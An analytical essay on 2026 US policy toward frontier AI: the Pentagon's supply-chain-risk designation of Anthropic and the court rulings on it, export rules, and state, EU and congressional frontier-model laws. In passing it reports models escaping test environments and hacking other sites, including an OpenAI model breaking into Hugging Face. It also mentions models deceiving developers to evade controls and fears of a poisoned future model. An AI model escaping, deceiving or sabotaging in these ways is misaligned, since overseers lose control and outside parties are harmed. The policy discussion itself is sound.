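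The November rule does not cover access to AI models. The administration finished a voluntary framework for them in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary only in name and that companies comply because of the June letter.

The rule also removed the only entry on the control list written for AI models. The Biden administration had added it in January 2025 to cover the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, defined as those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The Trump administration never enforced the entry, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) it has now deleted it along with most of the rule that created it. Export law suits weights better than any other part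 of an AI system, because weights are a file that a foreign army could copy, keep and run on its own machines. To stop a company from sending such a file abroad, the department would now probably have to use its general rules about dangerous buyers or write another letter.

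## Supply-chain risk: a category for saboteurs applied to an AI company

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category Congress wrote to keep foreign saboteurs out of American systems. The export order barring foreigners from access to the company's models came three months later.

A supply-chain risk is hard for a buyer to see. A router with hidden code works like any other router until somebody uses the code, so an official who compares only price and quality will miss the danger. Congress therefore gave officials the power to exclude a supplier without following the usual contracting procedures.

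### Huawei

The familiar case is Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned American companies against buying from it, because the Chinese government might use the equipment to spy or disrupt networks. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment and from contracting with companies that used it. Congress later provided nearly $5 billion to help small American carriers replace Chinese equipment.

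Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027 without having to show that the company meant to harm its customers. British engineers had reported serious defects in Huawei's code in 2019, but officials blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Governments worried mainly that China could give Huawei orders, since a 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Exclusion suited that danger, because each software update could introduce new risks and no contract with Huawei would bind Beijing.

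Congress banned Huawei by name. Two other statutes let officials exclude a supplier without asking Congress for a new law each time.

### Two statutes with similar wording

Congress passed the first, now Section 3252 of Title 10, in December 2010. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), legislators feared that the globalisation of the information technology industry had exposed military networks to attack. The second, Section 4713 of Title 41, dates from December 2018, a year after the government removed the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from its computers.

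| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Pentagon leaders | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct matters | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
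| Products covered | Technology for national security systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks | Information and telecommunications technology generally |
| Advance notice to the supplier | No | Yes, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Where the supplier sues | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic in 2026 | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

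Under either statute, an official can exclude a supplier from government contracts and stop other contractors from using it as a subcontractor on covered systems. The official must first find in writing that this is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain the decision to Congress. Neither statute lets an official stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

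Section 3252 does not provide the hearing that contractors normally get before the government bars them. The California court presumed that Congress saw no need for one because most adversaries are foreigners without a constitutional right to a hearing. That assumption did not hold for Anthropic, an American company.

### The dispute over two limits

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without human control.

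In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

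On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what national defence needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would have forced the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems, while the Act would have forced Anthropic to supply it. A government can sincerely consider a product essential and its maker unreliable, but it can't pursue both remedies.

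Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal reasons came afterwards. On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum describing the company as hostile. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, relying on both statutes. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The company sued in both courts on 9 March.

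### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read Section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", which do not include a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But the company showed, without contradiction, that it cannot access a model running on the Pentagon's systems. Each deployed model is a fixed copy, and the Pentagon and its contractors test every replacement before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model with opaque inner workings.

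The remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic itself, and the memorandum based much of that distrust on the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the two limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

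The Pentagon had also skipped steps that might have caught a mistake. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one, saying that a reorganisation had given his office the task. So the official who judged whether the supplier was dangerous was also trying to get better terms from it. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the statute requires them to. The government conceded that the ban on all commercial dealings had no legal basis and did not defend it.

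### What a supplier does, or why

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion on 25 September. Judge Neomi Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the court read the definition of supply-chain risk.

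Anthropic argued that the law was written against hostile states and other bad actors, so it applied only to suppliers that intended harm. The majority disagreed, defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition mentions a motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic met both definitions because it controls how people may use Claude and declines to allow some uses.

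Henderson, dissenting, read the same words as covering "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On this reading, a supplier must both have bad intentions and hide what it is doing. Under the majority's reading, the supplier's reasons are irrelevant, and only its control over the product and the effect on the user matter.

Both sides can find support in the statute's wording. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, adding unwanted functions, which suggests that the other items do not require malice. But lawyers usually read a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" in light of the specific words before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" describe the conduct of enemies. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's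 own words point to other threats.

Suppose a company hires out lorries with limiters that hold them to 60 miles an hour, and the contract says so. This fits the majority's definitions, because the company controls the lorry's operation and denies the driver a higher speed. It would fit the dissent's reading only if the company had hidden the limiter to strand an army convoy. The table applies both readings to software.

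| What the supplier does | Majority's reading | Dissent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hides code that copies files to a foreign spy agency | Risk | Risk |
| Secretly trains a model to fail in certain military operations | Risk | Risk |
| Openly forbids some uses in the contract and is able to enforce the ban | Risk, if officials find the ban too restrictive | No risk |
| Sells software that locks when the customer's licence expires | Arguably a risk | No risk |

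The last two rows include a lot of ordinary commercial software. An agency must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure would work, so the majority's reading does not make every licence a security threat. But the majority also said that courts owe the Pentagon more deference on national security, which makes those required findings a weaker limit.

### Where the two courts conflict

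The two rulings can both be right about the meaning of "supply-chain risk" because they apply different statutes. Lin applied one about what "an adversary" may do to "subvert" a system, and Katsas applied a 2018 statute about what "any person" may do to "manipulate" a product. Congress chose broader words in the 2018 statute, and a court may reasonably read them more broadly.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same officials and the same few days. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. The court also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

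The two sides were arguing about the contract, and Hegseth raised the designation as a penalty for not signing. But in California the government had said it was worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, a danger that signing would not have removed. Hegseth's announcement also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and its ideology, which have no bearing on whether a product works. Lin's account of the motive fits these facts better, though an official can resent a company's speech and still have a sound reason not to rely on the company.

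### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a soldier whose software refuses a lawful order during a battle is in the same trouble whether a spy or a scrupulous engineer caused the refusal. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them for an exception in real time. No commander would want an operation to depend on that call. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

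Another argument is that voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but can't remove Amodei. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance such risks. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer added at the hearing in May that Anthropic might announce new limits later.

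Anthropic's best argument is that the law exists for dangers the buyer cannot see. Ordinary purchasing decisions can't protect a buyer from a fault nobody knows about, but a buyer can refuse, negotiate or plan around a written contract term, and the Pentagon had planned around these two terms for two years. Treating such a term as sabotage also discourages honesty, because a supplier that doubts its product is safe for some use has reason to keep quiet if saying so may lead to exclusion.

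The evidence on whether Anthropic could stop a soldier mostly favours the company. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted. Lin's order describes one such episode in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and says that Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. In the military version, the two limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon typed.

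Even so, Anthropic trains every version of Claude to follow certain values, and a model might refuse an order that its makers never considered. Katsas said at the hearing that, even leaving aside a "kill switch", the government would still be concerned about an unpredictable model. The Pentagon is entitled to worry about that, but every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so an unpredictability test would exclude the whole industry. The Pentagon excluded only Anthropic and kept buying from the others, so something else must have distinguished Anthropic, and the majority's reading of the statute leaves officials largely free to decide what that is.

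### Declining to buy

The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. Lin says so repeatedly in the ruling, and Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many others had never raised its concerns.

The government answered that this would not reach Claude inside other companies' products. That is a real gap, since the Pentagon mostly received the model through contractors. Lin pointed to rules that restrict subcontracts with firms the government has formally barred, but firms are usually barred for fraud or bad performance, so those rules fit this case poorly. A clause in the Pentagon's own contracts would have fitted better. Hegseth had already ordered such a clause for AI services in January, and officials could have extended it to any AI component in a weapon or a classified network. It would have applied to every supplier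 with similar limits, without any accusation of sabotage.

A contract clause would have spread more slowly than an exclusion, but speed seems to have mattered little. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but Hegseth skipped that step by citing an urgent national security interest. The Pentagon could have heard Anthropic's response and still removed Claude on the same schedule. It reaffirmed the exclusion on 3 June, after Anthropic had asked it to reconsider, but by then it was defending its decision in court.

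The designation put more pressure on Anthropic than a decision not to buy would have. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The pressure did not get the Pentagon the term it wanted, though it may work better on companies with less money for lawyers.

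### After the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's petition, which says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues in the petition that an American company now gets less protection than foreign groups the government accuses of terrorism.

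The complaint about procedure has some support in the D.C. Circuit's recent decisions. In a 2026 case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, the court would not presume that giving Hesai an earlier chance to reply would have made no difference. According to the petition, the majority in Anthropic's case treated the missing notice as a harmless error.

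On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to do so, and neither side had announced a settlement. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. Its appeal against her earlier, temporary order was already on hold while the judges in Washington considered the other statute.

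For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors. Officials have not treated the company as a saboteur in other matters. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, started using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, about a month after Hegseth signed the determination.

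## Categories written for AI

The Commerce Department and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic under statutes that Congress had written for other dangers. A legislature can instead write a category specifically for AI, with its own trigger and remedy. California, New York and Illinois have done this for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and so has the European Union. Congress has not, although its members had three substantial bills to choose from by early December 2026.

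### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises its duties). The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations to train, including later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 order used the same computing threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* takes to mean companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

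A separate definition states which harms those companies must plan for. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
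- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law relies mostly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. But the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state cannot require better ones or keep a model off the market. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had already published such policies voluntarily, so for them the law mainly made existing promises enforceable.

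New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments let a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, write detailed rules. Every three months, large developers will have to send the office a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reporting on internal use matters because a model can escape or sabotage work before its release.

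### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", separate from its rules on high-risk uses such as running a water supply. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this of any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold, for instance because it has many users.

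Europe also defines the harm more broadly. A systemic risk is one that can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, through a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition sets no casualty threshold. Since August 2025, developers have had to test such models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers and, if necessary, to restrict or recall a model, which neither American state can do.

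### A classified threshold

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created the category "covered frontier model". As Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* explains, officials were to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what score would put a model in the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation. A developer may ask whether a forthcoming model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

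The table compares these categories as they stood in early December 2026.

| Category | Status | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same | Much the same, under a regulator that can write rules |
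| EU, models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Leading capabilities, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents; possible recall |
| US order, covered frontier models | Framework finished in August 2026 but unpublished | Classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary early access for the government |

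The American order has the narrowest trigger because it depends on hacking skill alone. It would not cover a model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of a model with striking hacking skills. Its category was written from scratch but is still built around that one recent danger.

### The bills before Congress

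The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three main bills, began in June 2026 as part of a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced the part about frontier models seven weeks later, on 23 July, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's computing threshold and nearly all of its definition of catastrophic risk. It sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, while a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A private assessor would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of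 its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department would license the assessors but not the models.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two bills from the first week of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's bill, FRONTIER, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models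 take against other people.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Celeste Maloy, the Republican co-sponsor of SAFE, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before releasing it, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. They would not need the NSA's approval or have to fix the problems it found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't say what happens if the NSA hasn't finished testing after 21 days. Presumably the company could still release the model.

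### What the new definitions inherit

The American legal definitions of catastrophic harm are new, but they start from an old list. California's begins with the four types of weapon in the CBRN list, as most companies' safety policies did. FRONTIER's July text adds cyber weapons, making the phrase "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon". Specialists have argued for two decades over whether cyber weapons should count as weapons of mass destruction. Listing them together does little harm in this bill, which can be applied without resolving that dispute. The bill separately requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the consequence is a company's duty to assess the risk, not a threat of retaliation.

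CBRN weapons are a sensible place to begin, since the harm could be enormous and testers know how to measure whether a model helps with them. The lists also include autonomous crime and evading control, dangers that no weapons treaty considered. Europe's code of practice, a guide that developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, names CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The American definitions leave out harmful manipulation.

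The conditions around the list are the bigger problem. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A law on frontier models seems meant for incidents like this, but California's definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if that materially increases catastrophic risk, so it would include some escapes that injure nobody, but not those that also involve no deception. FRONTIER's July text drops the injury requirement and lists "loss of control" by itself, which fits the danger better because regulators most need to hear about near misses.

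The phrase "single incident" also excludes harm that builds up slowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft behind FRONTIER left the phrase out, unlike the state laws. The July text restored it, and there is a case for that choice. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably contribute to more than 50 serious injuries over several years, as cars and painkillers do. Without the phrase, nearly every popular model would count as a catastrophic risk, and the category would no longer distinguish one model from another. Slow harm needs its own law, perhaps on product safety, but legislators who have passed a law on "catastrophic risk" may think they have already covered AI's gravest effects.

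The omission of concentrated power is harder to excuse. Both SB 53 and FRONTIER exclude the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A company's framework therefore need not consider what the federal government might lawfully do with the company's model, which was the subject of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Some legislators are trying to cover dangers that the older lists miss. A bill announced by Rep. Whitesides's office would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, track how far AI systems can develop their successors. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to slow such development deliberately. SAFE would go further by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require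 human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Legislators would not have found that remedy in the law on weapons, exports or procurement.

### Thresholds that age

A computing threshold is practical because a company knows before it starts training whether the law will apply. But the threshold goes out of date. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross it with models that are no longer exceptional, and better training methods let a company stay below it while building a model as dangerous as those above it.

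The July text of FRONTIER deals with only one of these changes. Officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but they could only raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, but the legislature has to pass them. Europe's arrangement handles these changes best, because the Commission can change the threshold itself and can also designate a model that falls below it.

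The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a more basic objection, that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. A powerful AI system may combine several models with other software, and its abilities depend on the combination. Warner's bill partly meets this objection because it would cover any model, or system combining models, that shows or could be modified to show high performance at tasks posing serious risks to security or public health. That wording should age well, but applying it requires testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues of a developer's similar proposal that a required assessment binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, the government could do the testing itself.

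### Whether a new statute is better

In principle, a statute written for AI has most of the advantages over a borrowed category. Its remedy can match the danger. SAFE would let officials require a safeguard directly, whereas in June the Commerce Department had to cut off foreigners' access to get a better filter. Such a statute also has a firmer legal basis. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing in the June order without authority from a new or existing statute. Ten days later the administration invoked an existing export statute, and the challenge to its reading of that statute ended without a ruling.

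Affected companies could also object earlier, because FRONTIER would require officials to make their rules through ordinary public notice and comment, the process that exposed the mistake in the 2015 draft on intrusion software. A company that receives a private letter or fails a classified test has much less basis for objecting.

The statutes that have passed are weaker than this. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53, signed exactly a year after the veto, has no shutdown requirement. New York's legislature had passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that brought the act into line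 with California's removed it. Each law needed a compromise to be enacted, and the requirements left in both were for disclosure.

That may be a fair first step, but it would have done little in June 2026, when officials feared that a model already on sale had a serious flaw. SB 53 had been in force for five months but gave nobody the power to suspend the model. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards.

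The more familiar complaint about categories written for AI is that they are slow to take effect. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission could not fine developers under those rules until August 2026, more than five years after the draft. Most of SAFE's measures would begin 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, that would be December 2028, when the models in use would be several generations newer.

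SAFE partly addresses this objection, because it would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a dangerous model almost at once. This suggests that borrowing is faster only while no suitable law exists. Once a legislature has created an emergency power, an official can use it as quickly as an is-informed letter, under conditions that are already public.

How long a category lasts also depends on who writes it. Biden's AI order lasted fifteen months, and the export control entry for model weights lasted less than two years. Both were written for AI, and the executive branch created and removed both. A statute is harder to undo, though Congress can override state laws and considered doing so repeatedly in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall as written, because it would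 have overridden state AI laws.

### Licensing without a licence

The June order contains a clause denying that it authorises any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Many observers think the government has such a requirement anyway. Soon after the order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had been an involuntary approval system from the start.

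On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress bases its case on these events, arguing that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

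That inference is reasonable but rests on two companies. OpenAI might have agreed without the example, since it had its own reasons to stay on good terms with officials who buy its products. It also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The clearest test would be a company that declined the government's request and released its model anyway, though that company would risk its business if the request was not really voluntary.

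A real licensing law would have drawbacks too. RANE warns that limits on releases could slow American developers and help Chinese competitors, an objection that applies equally to MONITOR and the present arrangement. But under a licensing statute, applicants normally know what standard they must meet and where they can appeal. The current standard is classified, and the administration has not published the framework. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving one political party as a "trusted partner" for early access before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but outsiders could not easily find out if they had. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as company-by-company intervention without clear rules.

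Just Security expected courts to stop any permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. That is probably right about a formal system, but a request is much harder to challenge in court, particularly when the only party entitled to sue has agreed to it.

### Whether the stopgap delayed a law

Defenders of borrowing can say that existing categories provide some control until legislators write new ones. The risk is that legislators feel less need to hurry, and that officials get used to powers nobody voted to give them.

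The months after June offer some evidence that a stopgap can prompt a law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require a means of shutting down advanced AI systems. Lieu's office, in *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, gave as one reason that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block such models in September. By December all three leading bills contained that power. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR in effect formalises what the administration already does.

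The letter of 12 June was only one cause of the legislation. Obernolte and Trahan's draft came out about a week before it, and Bullock dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Sponsors of the December bills talk mostly about models that broke out of tests and hacked other companies, and those incidents would have put pressure on Congress whatever the Commerce Department had done. The letter probably affected the kind of power legislators now think normal more than it affected when they started drafting bills.

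This activity has not produced a law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. That week senators saw no prospect of movement on a "kill switch" bill from the Republican John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders or a safety bill from Josh Hawley, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. All unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump would still have to sign any law that put conditions on powers his administration now uses unconditionally.

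The executive branch keeps adding to the stopgap. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. FRONTIER's July text would have given them a year from enactment to arrange their first audit. Legislators could conclude that the matter is being handled, or that Congress is losing control of it.

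Congress would not necessarily have moved faster if officials had refused to borrow existing categories. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines did not cover aeroplanes, and Congress took fourteen years to amend it.
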